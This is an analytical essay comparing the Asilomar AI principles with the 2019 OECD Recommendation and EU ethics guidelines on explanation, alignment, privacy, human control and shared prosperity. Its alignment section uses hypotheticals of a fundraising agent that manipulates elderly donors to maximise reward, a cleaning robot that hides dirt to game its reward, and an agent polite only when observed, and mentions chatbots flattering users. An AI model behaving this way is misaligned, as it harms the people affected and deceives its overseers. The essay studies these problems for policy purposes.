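- Organisations can assess a system's likely impact before and during its use, with an effort proportionate to the risk. One method is red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail or misbehave.
- Whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who report legitimate concerns should have protection.
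- When two requirements conflict, such as accuracy and explainability, the organisation should record its choice and its reasons. If no choice is ethically acceptable, the project should not go ahead in that form.
- People who suffer an unjust harm should have an accessible way to obtain redress.

Asilomar Principle 9 comes with no procedure, so requirement 1.7 of the EU guidelines, on accountability, is much more useful to someone whom a system has harmed. It is less useful to an engineer who is wondering whether to work on a system that troubles her. Under Principle 9, she shares responsibility for what happens, while the EU requirement mainly covers what her employer should set up. The OECD principles and the EU guidelines both recast Principle 9. The duty now falls on organisations, and its main aim is to have someone answer for results.

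### A parole decision under the three texts

The practical differences are easier to see in the case of a prisoner applying for parole. The prison service uses a risk score, bought from a software company, that estimates how likely each applicant is to commit another crime. The parole board sees that his score is in the high-risk range and refuses to release him. His true risk is low, but a clerk had attached another man's assault record to his file.

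| | Asilomar principles | OECD Recommendation (2019) | EU guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | Not specified | The company and the prison service, according to their roles | The organisations that developed and deployed the score |
| What must they explain? | The system's part in the decision, and why it caused harm | The factors and logic behind the score | How the system reached the score, how far it influenced the board, and why the prison service uses it |
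| To whom? | A competent human authority | The prisoner | The prisoner, in terms he can follow, and auditors |
| With what remedy? | None | A chance to challenge the score | Accessible and adequate redress |

Asilomar Principle 8 applies only if parole counts as "judicial decision-making", and in many places a parole board is an administrative body, not a court. If the principle applies, a judge or an inspector could examine the explanation and might spot the mistake. If it doesn't, Principle 7 still means that somebody should be able to find out what went wrong. Neither principle entitles the prisoner to see anything.

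The OECD text would serve him better. He would learn that an assault had counted against him, and could reply that he never committed one. The prison service would then find the clerk's mistake through traceable records. But the Recommendation doesn't specify who should hear his challenge, how soon, or whether the board must reconsider, so he could show that his score was wrong and still be in prison.

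Of the three texts, only the EU guidelines include redress. They don't define it, so it could mean a corrected file, a new hearing or compensation. They also call for particular attention to vulnerable people, who arguably include prisoners. Since the guidelines are voluntary, a prisoner would still need national law to force anyone to act.

In this version of the case, a single wrong fact caused the error. Now suppose every fact in his file is correct. A neural network gave him a high score because dozens of details about him, in combination, resembled those of men who went on to reoffend, but the prediction is wrong about him. His file has no mistake to find, so he can only contest the score if someone can explain how the network weighed those details.

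### Can anyone give the explanation?

Explaining the decisions of many machine-learning systems was an unsolved technical problem in 2019. Robbins noted that ethicists, companies and policy-makers widely agreed that AI should be explicable, but researchers had made little progress towards it. Even the more successful methods, he wrote, offered only educated guesses, because they used one algorithm to look for patterns in the results of another. He also considered a convict whom an algorithm labels high-risk. Telling a judge that the convict's data resembled training data tagged as high-risk would be accurate but useless, because the judge needs to know whether the label was due to a threat the convict had made or to the colour of his skin.

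The EU guidelines acknowledge that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and call such cases "black box" algorithms. Other measures may then be necessary, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. The guidelines contrast a poor shopping recommendation, which matters little, with a decision on parole.

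These substitutes help a government decide whether to buy a system, but they don't help the prisoner much. An audit might find that the score is right about nine prisoners in ten, but he still wouldn't know whether it was right about him. Robbins makes the same criticism of explanations that describe a model in general, including its training data, tests for bias and overall performance. They help society decide whether to accept the system, but they don't show which factors counted in a particular decision.

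Robbins would instead attach the duty to decisions. If a decision needs an explanation, whoever makes it should not use machine learning; otherwise, an opaque system may be fine. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argued that a general duty to explain would rule it out. His description of this software as unable to cause harm seems too generous, since an operator might trust it when it misses a case. But the example counts against requiring explanations from every system. This objection largely doesn't apply to the EU text, because its duty depends on the seriousness of the decision. The OECD clause has no such threshold, only the phrase "appropriate to the context".

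His most ambitious argument, that explicable machine learning would be pointless, goes too far. He reasons that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. But a parole board may be sure that past violence should count and that race should not, without knowing how much weight to give to violence, age or time served. Estimating such weights from data is a large part of what machine learning is for. Some of its simpler methods also produce a short formula that people can read, so a board doesn't have to choose between an opaque model and rules written by hand.

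Opacity remains a problem in 2026. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes it as serious in criminal justice, health care and finance. The usual remedy is an algorithm that approximates the black box after the fact. Critics call the results rationalisations, because an approximation can give the same score as the original model for different reasons. A prisoner could therefore receive a clear account of factors that had little to do with his result. The paper makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how well anyone can explain particular current models, so it is better evidence that the dispute is still open than of how large the problem is.

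The OECD also softened its text in the 2024 revision. AI actors should now provide plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", a condition absent from the 2019 clause. The OECD lists this among changes meant to clarify what AI actors should disclose. People adversely affected by a system should still receive information that lets them challenge the output, but the text no longer specifies that this must include the factors and logic.

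The EU guidelines imply a better solution for the parole board. A parole decision is serious enough to require a real explanation. If a black-box score can't provide one, and no trade-off between accuracy and explanation is ethically acceptable, the prison service should not use it in that form. It could instead use a short list of published factors, each worth a fixed number of points. This score might be somewhat less accurate, but a prisoner could add up his own points and show the board any mistakes.

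## Human values, value alignment, privacy and human control

The OECD Recommendation and the EU guidelines, both from 2019, kept Asilomar's principle on human values and gave it a firmer basis in law. They kept much less of the principle on value alignment, which sounds similar but concerns the machine's own goals. The EU guidelines preserved the principles on privacy and human control better than the OECD Recommendation did, although for privacy this was partly due to European data protection law.

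| Asilomar principle | OECD Recommendation (2019) | EU guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Value alignment | Recast | Narrowed |
| 11. Human values | Carried over | Carried over |
| 12. Personal privacy | Narrowed | Narrowed, but EU law supplied most of the rest |
| 13. Liberty and privacy | Narrowed | Carried over |
| 16. Human control | Narrowed | Carried over |

### Human values (Principle 11)

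Under Principle 11, AI systems should be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Clause 1.2(a) of the OECD Recommendation covers nearly all of this. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout the life of a system. These values include freedom, dignity, autonomy, equality, diversity, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. Cultural diversity is the one doubtful item, though the doubt is too small to change the verdict. The OECD text has only the word "diversity", which could mean a mix of ages and ethnic groups as easily as a variety of cultures.

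The guidelines of the European Commission's expert group cover the subject at greater length. Their first chapter groups the relevant rights into five families: dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. Culture comes under dignity, which means that AI systems should protect people's "personal and cultural sense of identity". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, one of the chapter's main sources, also commits the Union to respecting cultural, religious and linguistic diversity.

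The important change is from ideals to rights. People can share an ideal of dignity without agreeing on what it forbids, which probably helped Principle 11 reach 90% support. A legal right comes with a text, a history of court decisions and rules about when a government may limit it. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence gave this as a reason for its approach, arguing in its draft that decades of applying fundamental rights in the EU would give companies and users more certainty about what to expect.

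Suppose an employer wants software that watches its workers' faces for signs of boredom. A critic could object under Principle 11 that this is incompatible with human dignity, and the employer could reply that it has a different idea of dignity. Under the EU guidelines, the employer should have the system's effect on fundamental rights assessed before development begins, including whether any interference with those rights is necessary in a democratic society to protect the rights of others. European human rights judges have used a similar test for decades, so the two sides would at least have past cases to argue from.

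The 2019 texts draw on human rights documents that place no general duties directly on private companies. The EU Charter binds the Union's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The OECD cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty. Companies that follow the 2019 texts are therefore mostly voluntarily accepting duties that the law places on states.

### Aligning a system and binding its makers (Principle 10)

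Under Principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous AI systems so that their goals and behaviour are assured to match human values "throughout their operation". Someone therefore has to be able to show what the system's goals are. OECD clause 1.2 instead applies to people, stating that AI actors should respect human values.

People can meet the second demand and fail the first, because an AI system may not act on the good values of the people who train it. Suppose a charity's staff obey the law, respect their donors and would never frighten anyone into giving. They train an AI agent to write fundraising messages and reward it according to how much money the messages bring in. The agent learns that alarming messages to elderly people raise the most money, and sends thousands of them before anyone notices.

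Conversely, a secret police force's surveillance system might do exactly what its officers want. Making the system more obedient would not help, because the officers' aims are the problem. The obvious remedy here is rules for the people who build and use AI, and Principle 10 helps little unless someone can say whose values count as human values. The 2019 drafters therefore had good reason to write duties for people, but those duties do not replace the one in Principle 10.

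The EU draft shows the same shift in its vocabulary. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wanted AI to have an "ethical purpose", by which it meant the purpose "of developers, deployers and users of AI" rather than a system's goals. The group said this purpose consisted of respect for rights, principles and values.

An undated OECD web page explaining clause 1.2 comes closer to Asilomar. It recommends "values-alignment" in AI systems, so that their behaviour fits human-centred values "throughout their operation", a phrase that also ends Principle 10. The phrase is common, but together with the term "values-alignment" it suggests that whoever wrote the page knew either the Asilomar principle or the research behind it.

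The page is weak evidence that the Recommendation covers alignment, because governments adopted the clause but not the page's explanation of it. The explanation also addresses a system's behaviour without mentioning its goals. The measures it lists are mostly procedures for organisations, such as human rights impact assessments, codes of conduct and quality labels. A charity could complete all of these and still not know what goals its AI fundraising agent had learned to pursue. Principle 10 therefore counts as recast in the OECD text, which places the duty on the people around the system.

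### Does "behave as intended" cover alignment?

The EU guidelines arguably did cover value alignment, under another name. Requirement 1.2, on technical robustness, calls for systems that "reliably behave as intended", even if their surroundings change or someone tries to interfere with them. The rest of the guidelines require developers' intentions to respect fundamental rights. If those intentions match human values, a system that behaves as intended will match them too.

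Other passages support this reading. As one technical method, the guidelines suggest building rules into a system's architecture, for example by listing things it must never do or by letting it consider only plans that meet the requirements. Such rules constrain the machine as well as its makers. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had also written in its draft that systems must continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This is a recognisable alignment problem, because trainers might correct a system thousands of times a day during development, but customers might hardly ever correct it afterwards.

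For most systems in use in 2019, the argument works. A bank buys a fraud detector to flag fraudulent payments, and can compare its flags with the payments that later turn out to be fraudulent. The argument is weaker for the highly autonomous systems in Principle 10, because people can specify something different from what they intend.

*A definition of AI* (2018), a companion paper by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes a machine that photographs a floor, decides whether the floor is dirty, and cleans it if so. The paper also explains reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward signal for good decisions and its goal is "to maximize the positive reward received". If engineers trained the cleaner this way and rewarded it whenever its camera showed a clean floor, it could learn to push the dirt under the sofa, which would earn the reward but would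 not be what the engineers wanted.

If "intended" means what the engineers really wanted, which seems the natural reading, the cleaner fails requirement 1.2. It would therefore be too harsh to call Principle 10 "dropped". But the requirement is about behaviour, whereas Principle 10 is also about goals, and two systems can behave identically in every test and have different goals. If supervisors read the fundraising agent's messages during testing and reward the polite ones, the agent might learn to be polite in general, or only when someone is reading. Supervised tests could not distinguish these outcomes, which an assurance about the agent's goals would have to do.

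Principle 10 doesn't explain how to assure that a system's goals align with human values, and nobody could have provided a general method in 2017. So the EU drafters gave up an aspiration more than a working safeguard. They kept the part about reliable behaviour, which engineers could test, so the principle counts as narrowed. They warned in a footnote to the draft that self-improving systems might lose alignment with human values, but they did not otherwise consider that a system's goals could go wrong on their own.

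### The OECD's "human-defined objectives"

The OECD's definition of an AI system had a similar effect. In 2019 it defined one as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under Asilomar Principle 16, people should delegate decisions to AI "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". People might fail to meet that condition, but every AI system met the OECD's version automatically because it was part of the definition.

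Under a literal reading of the OECD's definition, a system that had acquired an objective nobody gave it was not an AI system, so none of the OECD principles applied to it. The drafters almost certainly didn't mean this. AIGO, the OECD's expert group, was probably describing the technology its members knew. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had taken the same view a few months earlier, writing that current systems receive their goals from people and "do not define their own goals", though some have more freedom over how to achieve them. It listed a machine's ability to define its own purpose among the unsolved problems in building general AI, which could do most of what humans can.

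The definition covered some alignment problems, such as that of the floor cleaner, whose objective humans defined badly. But it left out objectives that a system picks up during training without anyone choosing them, which are among the hardest to give assurances about.

On 8 November 2023, the OECD changed its definition of an AI system, removing the words "human-defined" and describing a system as working "for explicit or implicit objectives". In a post explaining the change, the OECD wrote that objectives are explicit when a developer programs them directly. They can be implicit when they are contained in rules that people write, or when a system "is capable of learning new objectives". One of its examples was ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers.

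A later OECD post, *What is AI?*, is more open about what developers don't know. It says that when a system learns by imitating data, the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". Some systems also develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The post adds that if a system keeps learning after its release, the new learning can invalidate earlier assurances about its safety. Developers would then need assurances for "all future versions of the system under all possible future data trajectories". The phrase "throughout their operation" in Principle 10 would require something close to this, but the post explains more clearly why it is so difficult.

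The new definition may have a personal link to Asilomar. A reposting of the OECD's 2023 explanation credits the explanation to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke at the Asilomar conference and is well known for his work on value alignment. This doesn't show that the Asilomar principles influenced the definition. Chatbots were famous by then and fitted the old definition badly, which gave governments an obvious reason to revise it.

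Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the change. He points out that the 2019 definition implied a role for people twice, since they defined the objectives and designed the system to operate with some level of autonomy, and that the 2023 version has neither. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the words "designed to operate", but in July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a definition that does not mention objectives at all. He argues that such definitions hide the companies behind the technology. For example, he objects to the panel's statement that chatbots "developed" a habit of flattering their users, because in his account companies' training methods strengthened the habit and executives then released the chatbots.

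Salvaggio is right that the companies should answer for this. But he also describes the flattery as a by-product of a business model, so nobody had to write it down as an objective. Calling that objective human-defined would make the companies' responsibility clearer but would misdescribe the system. The OECD tried to avoid this choice by explaining in a blog post that people can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development, and that responsibility for harm ultimately rests with humans. This position is reasonable, but it would have more authority if it were in the definition itself.

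The new definition allowed for the alignment problem but did not add a duty to solve it. Clause 1.2 still places its duties on AI actors.

### Control over personal data (Principle 12)

Principle 12 gives people "the right to access, manage and control the data they generate", because of AI systems' power to analyse it. It is the only Asilomar principle that explicitly gives individuals a right. The OECD's clause 1.2(a) instead lists "privacy and data protection" among its values, and clause 1.4 includes privacy among the risks that AI actors should manage. Neither clause entitles people to see, correct or delete their data. The OECD keeps privacy as something that organisations should respect, so the principle counts as narrowed.

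The OECD's earlier privacy guidelines, which its preamble cites, fill part of the gap. Under these, people should be able to obtain the data that an organisation holds about them, challenge it and have mistakes corrected or erased, so the drafters had little reason to repeat this. But the privacy guidelines are not binding either, and adherents' own laws varied widely. The United States, for instance, had no general federal privacy law in 2019, so Americans would often have had no statutory right to the control described in Principle 12.

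EU requirement 1.3 is much more detailed than the OECD's wording, but most of it concerns what organisations do with data. They should protect privacy throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, and make sure that nobody uses it to discriminate unfairly. The heading on access to data covers which employees may see people's data and when, rather than people's access to their own data, as in Principle 12. When the guidelines came out, a news item from the Society for Computers and Law summarised the requirement as calling for individuals to have "full control over their own data", but those words don't appear in it.

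In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation had already given people most of what Principle 12 promised. Since May 2018 it had let them see and correct the personal data an organisation held about them and, in some circumstances, have it deleted or take a copy to a competitor. Courts and regulators enforced these rights, which would have existed without the Asilomar principles or the EU guidelines.

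The principle is harder to apply to data that AI systems infer about people. A woman who buys unscented soap and vitamins generates a shopping record, but if a shop's software infers from it that she is pregnant, it isn't clear whether she "generated" that conclusion. Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research, whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed about the principle, was worried about such inferences. He expected AI to create a "persona" for each person, with personality traits and emotional make-up, and he wanted control over how it did so.

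Requirement 1.3 is clearer than Principle 12 in covering information that a system generates about its users as well as what they provide. It warns that records of behaviour can reveal someone's sexual orientation, religion or politics. Under data protection law, the shopper can ask to see personal data that the shop has inferred about her, but her right to take data elsewhere covers what she provided and not what the shop inferred. The EU guidelines protect a wider range of data than a narrow reading of Principle 12 would, but give her less control over it.

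A right to control data may also protect people less than it seems to. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence noted in its draft that people online "give consent without consideration", and thought that automatic identification, such as face recognition, would need entirely new ways of obtaining consent. Someone who clicks "agree" on forty websites a week has only nominal control over her data. Duties on the organisations that hold the data protect her even if she never reads a privacy notice, so the shift from rights to duties is not purely a loss.

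### Data and liberty (Principle 13)

Under Principle 13, applying AI to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". The words "or perceived" cover cases where people feel less free even though nobody has forbidden them to do anything. For example, if a city puts face-recognition cameras in its main square, some people may stop going to demonstrations there because they believe somebody is keeping a list, even if the city never misuses a recording.

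The OECD lists freedom, autonomy and privacy together, so an AI actor who respected all three would not use personal data to restrict anyone's real liberty. But the clause does not cover liberty that people only feel they have lost, so it is narrower than the Asilomar principle. This omission matters because fear of surveillance can change what people do even if the authorities take no further action.

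The EU guidelines come closer, and Principle 13 counts as carried over into them. Under individual freedom, they call for protection against unjustified surveillance, deception, unfair manipulation and threats to "mental autonomy". The camera scheme could count as unjustified surveillance even if nobody misused the recordings. The draft did not qualify "surveillance", and adding "unjustified" brought the final text nearer to Asilomar's "unreasonably". Both words allow some monitoring, for example to find a missing child, and both leave the limit open to argument.

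### Human control (Principle 16)

Principle 16 reads in part, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Under this principle, people choose both whether a machine should make a decision and how it should do so.

The OECD's nearest wording is in clause 1.2(b), under which AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination". On its own, the phrase could mean that people decide whether to use AI, or that they can intervene once a system is running. The OECD's explanatory page supports the second meaning, because it explains the phrase as a "human in the loop" and refers to human intervention and oversight. On this reading, someone has already delegated the decision, and the safeguard limits how the system carries it out.

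Two other features of the clause narrow the principle. "Such as" makes human determination one example of a safeguard, so an organisation could choose a different one. The safeguards also need only be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. In 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the heading of EU requirement 1.1. The new wording is clearer, but it is still only one example of a safeguard, and it still doesn't mention the choice of whether to delegate.

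EU requirement 1.1 describes three models of oversight. They are easiest to tell apart in one setting, such as a council office that uses AI to decide claims for housing benefit:

| Model | Meaning in the EU guidelines | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People can intervene in every decision cycle | An official can change each decision before it goes out |
| Human-on-the-loop | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation | Staff help to set up the system, then watch for odd patterns in its refusals |
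| Human-in-command | People oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and how to use it | The head of the office keeps claims from families with children away from the system |

The guidelines say that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A car's emergency brake, for instance, would be useless if it had to wait for a person's approval. Human-in-command is the model closest to Principle 16, because it can include deciding not to use AI in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff keep, and making sure that they can override the system. These choices cover both whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, so the principle counts as carried over.

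The wording can fairly be criticised for presenting the three models as options, since a council that chose only to monitor its system would have followed the guidelines on oversight without ever asking whether it should use AI. But that council would have trouble showing that it had met the guidelines' broader principle of respect for human autonomy, which calls for a division of work between people and machines that leaves "meaningful opportunity for human choice".

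Principle 16 doesn't specify which humans should choose. The head of a housing office and a person claiming benefit, for example, may want different things. In its draft of the EU guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence gave consumers and users a right to decide whether to be subject to direct or indirect AI decision-making, along with rights to opt out and to withdraw. The final principle of autonomy includes none of these rights. Requirement 1.1 refers instead to a narrower right, already in data protection law, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

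Refusing housing benefit would normally be serious enough. But if an official reviews the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, the processing is no longer solely automated. The claimant then can't use this right to keep AI out of her case, though she could have opted out under the draft.

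## Shared benefit and shared prosperity

Both 2019 texts include the idea that AI should benefit many people, but they only partly include the idea that people should share the wealth it creates. The OECD Recommendation addresses Principle 15, on shared prosperity, in half a sentence of a clause about work. The EU guidelines contain a general commitment to fair distribution that doesn't mention wealth.

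| Asilomar principle | OECD Recommendation (2019) | EU guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 14. Shared benefit | Carried over | Carried over |
| 15. Shared prosperity | Recast | Narrowed |

### Benefit and prosperity

Under Principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Principle 15 calls for sharing the economic prosperity that AI creates broadly enough "to benefit all of humanity". A product can satisfy one principle without satisfying the other. Suppose a company gives away an app that spots skin cancer in photographs, and earns billions of euros from insurers who pay for early warnings. The app satisfies Principle 14 because it benefits millions of patients, but if the billions go to a few dozen shareholders, the company does not satisfy Principle 15. The Future of Life Institute has itself blurred the distinction, listing "shared benefit and prosperity"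 as one principle in a submission to the United Nations.

People read even Principle 14 in different ways. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) quotes Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, who took it as a statement about ownership. He expected some person, company or nation to have advanced AI first, and summed up what the principle means for that owner as "It's not yours." Susan Craw, an AI researcher, supported a milder version, in which AI technologies as a whole should benefit many people but any particular one need not. John Havens, who directed IEEE's work on AI ethics, wanted the principle to hold regardless of a country's wealth. Patrick Lin worried that counting beneficiaries could justify severe harm to a small group if enough other people gained.

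*Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017) reported that, on Principle 15, the experts interviewed all agreed that AI must not benefit only the few. But Guruduth Banavar of IBM wanted to reword the principle so that prosperity would be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". This is a large change, because someone can have an opportunity and still gain nothing from it. His colleague Francesca Rossi, later a member of the EU expert group, connected the principle with IBM's work on education and re-skilling. Roman Yampolskiy expected all jobs, physical and mental, to disappear, and called shared prosperity "the only chance we have to be provided for". If he is right, re-skilling won't help. The OECD principles are much closer to IBM's reading than to his.

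### The nearest clauses in 2019

Under clause 1.1 of the OECD Recommendation, stakeholders should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", such as augmenting human capabilities, including more people from underrepresented groups, and reducing economic, social and gender inequalities. This is at least as demanding as Principle 14. If AI made the richest people 50% richer and everybody else 1% richer, it would benefit as many people as possible but increase inequality, which clause 1.1 aims to reduce. A weakness of clause 1.1 is that the OECD counts everyone AI affects as a stakeholder, so a cleaner who loses her job to a robot has the same duty of "responsible stewardship" as the company that made the robot.

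The closest match to Principle 15 is at the end of clause 2.4(c), under which governments should "aim to ensure that the benefits from AI are broadly and fairly shared". The wording resembles Asilomar's "shared broadly", but this is weak evidence that the OECD borrowed it. The OECD already had its own vocabulary for the subject, and the preamble cites an earlier OECD declaration on small businesses, productivity and "inclusive growth".

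Clause 2.4 is about labour policy. Its heading refers to building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market, and the words about sharing come after others on workers' safety, job quality, entrepreneurship and productivity. They don't limit the sharing to workers, so a government could cite the clause in support of a tax on AI profits. But a finance minister could reasonably read the whole clause as a matter for the labour minister. Principle 15 therefore counts as recast, because its concern remains only as part of a government's duty to help the workforce adjust.

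The EU guidelines address distribution in two places. Their principle of fairness includes a commitment to "equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs". Requirement 1.6, on societal and environmental well-being, states that AI should ideally benefit all human beings, "including future generations". "Ideally" allows for systems that can't help everyone, much as Asilomar's "as many people as possible" does. The European Commission left "ideally" out of its own summary, which states that AI systems "should benefit all human beings".

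The EU principle improves on Asilomar by covering the distribution of costs as well as benefits, which partly answers Lin's worry. For example, a council's fraud-detection software might save every taxpayer €20 a year but wrongly stop welfare payments to 300 families. Counting only the people who benefit would favour the software. Under the EU principle, the families' losses matter too, and the council would struggle to call that distribution just.

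Principle 15 is less closely reflected, because the fairness principle refers to benefits in general. The December 2018 draft was closer to Asilomar. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote there that equality entails "a fair distribution of the value added being generated by technologies", but the final text has no such phrase. The draft's principle of justice also called for an even distribution of AI's "positives and negatives", which the final text reworded as benefits and costs.

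The AI4People paper had discussed Principles 14 and 15 under justice, but the EU guidelines would probably have had a fairness principle without them.

### Whose prosperity?

The Asilomar Principles emphasise benefit to "all of humanity" by repeating the idea in Principle 23, which rules out developing superintelligence for the benefit of one state or organisation. The OECD's clause 1.1 also doesn't limit the benefits of AI to particular countries. Clause 2.4, however, is in the half of the Recommendation on national policies, so it covers only what each government does to prepare its own labour market.

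The preamble to the OECD AI Principles acknowledges this gap, recognising that AI may have "disparate effects within, and between societies and economies". To address the differences between countries, clause 2.5 recommends that governments, including those of developing countries, co-operate on responsible AI and foster the sharing of "AI knowledge, as appropriate". The OECD's definition of AI knowledge includes data, code, models and training programmes, so sharing it could help countries that can't afford to build their own. But the words "as appropriate" allow governments to decline to share.

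If a bank in a poor country buys software from a company in a rich one and dismisses 500 clerks, clause 2.4 calls on the poor country's government to help them retrain. The software company's profits, and most of the tax on them, stay in the rich country, where no clerks lost their jobs. Both governments could follow clause 2.4 while money moved from the poorer country to the richer one. This is the case Havens had in mind, and although Principle 15 is vague, it clearly does not recommend this outcome.

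The EU text combines a universal aim with a European purpose. Requirement 1.6 covers all human beings, as broad a scope as any in the Asilomar list. But the expert group presented its draft as a start on "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", meant to make Europe competitive and to let its citizens "fully reap AI's benefits". This interest in European prosperity is unsurprising, since the group was advising the European Commission. The guidelines therefore include people outside Europe among those who should benefit from AI, but make no one in particular responsible for ensuring that they do.

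### Training or a share of the wealth

The OECD's specific measures are about work. It says governments should equip people with skills and ensure "a fair transition for workers", partly through social dialogue (talks between governments, employers and unions). The clause also mentions training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and access to new opportunities.

An example shows how this differs from sharing wealth. Suppose an insurer replaces 60 clerks, each paid €30,000 a year, with an AI system that costs €500,000 a year. It saves €1.8 million a year in wages, or €1.3 million after paying for the system. Even if the government's transition programme finds all 60 clerks new jobs at their old salaries, the €1.3 million still goes to the insurer's owners every year, or to its customers if competition forces premiums down. Principle 15 concerns who gets that money,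 whereas clause 2.4 mostly concerns what happens to the clerks.

A good argument for the OECD's approach is that most people get most of their income from work, so the surest way to give them a share of AI's gains may be to help them into jobs where AI makes their work more valuable. The OECD (2024) offers some evidence for this, citing research showing that generative AI can improve the performance of less skilled workers. Labour ministries also already know how to provide training.

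The argument depends on employers continuing to need people. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor whom Conn interviewed, asked whether everyone or a select few would control the automation "if all the resources are automated". Training would not solve this problem, because someone who owns no part of the machines and whose labour nobody needs has nothing to sell. In April 2024 the OECD still found that AI had changed the quality of jobs more than their number, though it warned of a possible "significant shakeup". Clause 2.4 was therefore a sensible plan for the labour markets of 2019, but it provides little for the future that Yampolskiy expected, when Principle 15 would matter most.

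### The environmental addition

The OECD principles and the EU guidelines both cover the environment, which the Asilomar principles don't mention. The OECD included "protecting natural environments" and sustainable development in clause 1.1, and cited the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in its preamble. The EU draft put environmental harm under the principle of doing no harm, with a footnote on the computing power that AI uses, its data warehouses and the minerals in its batteries. By April 2019 the EU guidelines named the environment in the heading of requirement 1.6, which also covers other living beings.

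This change benefits future generations. A data centre that benefited everyone alive while using up a region's groundwater could satisfy Principle 14 but would conflict with requirement 1.6. Critics associate the Asilomar conference with longtermism, so it is odd that the EU text, rather than the Asilomar Principles, mentions future generations in its benefit clause. But the phrase appears beside passages on sustainability, and it is mainly about leaving them a habitable planet.

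The new aims also make clause 1.1 easier to satisfy without sharing anything. Its list of good outcomes begins with "such as", so a manufacturer that uses AI to cut its electricity consumption can fairly claim to be pursuing one of them, even if it keeps all the savings.

### Neither text has a mechanism

The Asilomar principles, the OECD Recommendation and the EU guidelines all lack a mechanism for sharing gains, which would have to specify at least who pays, who receives and how much. A 2% levy on AI companies' revenue, paid out equally to every adult, would qualify. Asilomar Principle 2 treats the matter as a research question: "How can we grow our prosperity through automation while maintaining people's resources and purpose?"

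The closest OECD provision is support for displaced workers. It specifies who receives support but not who pays for it, and it compensates people for a loss instead of giving them part of a gain. Companies and public bodies that follow the EU guidelines can influence how a particular system's benefits are distributed, but they can't redistribute a country's income. A hospital, for instance, can check that its appointment software doesn't favour patients with fast internet connections.

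Governments set taxes and welfare, and the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI put most of its advice to governments in a separate document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. EU institutions and member states have the main role in its 33 recommendations. The guidelines were therefore not the natural place for a redistribution scheme. The same reason doesn't explain the omission from the OECD Recommendation, because half of it is for governments.

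More specific instruments were possible, even without taxes. *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* describes "shared prosperity targets", in which AI companies would promise to increase the supply of good jobs across the economy by a measurable amount. Companies could adopt them voluntarily or with encouragement from regulators. Like clause 2.4, the targets depend on jobs and would do little for people if jobs became scarce. But they specify who is responsible, and outsiders could check whether a company had met its target.

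### What governments did

In April 2024 the OECD reported to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years. Its evidence came mostly from a database in which governments record their own AI policies. By January 2024 the database contained more than 300 initiatives related to clause 1.1 and more than 200 related to clause 2.4. Some initiatives are counted under more than one clause, since the report's counts for four of the ten clauses add up to more than the database's total of 1,020.

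The examples under clause 1.1 include French support for small businesses that want to use AI, a British programme on women in data science, and public consultations on AI policy in Chile and Canada. Several are environmental, such as Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. None of the examples distributes the income that AI generates, though all may be worthwhile, and helping small firms to adopt AI should spread its benefits somewhat.

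Governments fell well short of the fair transition for workers that clause 2.4 promises. They mostly paid for education and training, and many of the programmes were for people who would build AI systems. Australia co-funded doctoral scholarships with industry, for example, and the United Kingdom offered 2,500 places on master's conversion courses. These graduates were likely to benefit from AI anyway. The OECD concluded that countries still needed training that adequately targeted low-skilled workers, and that efforts to monitor AI's effects on the labour market and ease transitions appeared "limited to date".

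The OECD warned of an "AI divide" between countries and described some cross-border projects, such as Germany's FAIR Forward, which supported open AI development from 2019 to 2023, and a United Nations fact-checking tool used in Zambia, Kenya and Honduras. These projects share knowledge, as clause 2.5 recommends, but do not redistribute profits.

The report is weak evidence about whether anyone's share of the gains grew. It counts policies without measuring their effects on income or inequality, and governments might have adopted many of them without the Recommendation. It also repeats the statement that "evidence indicates progress" for all ten clauses, and clause 2.4 is the only one where it adds that governments need to do more.

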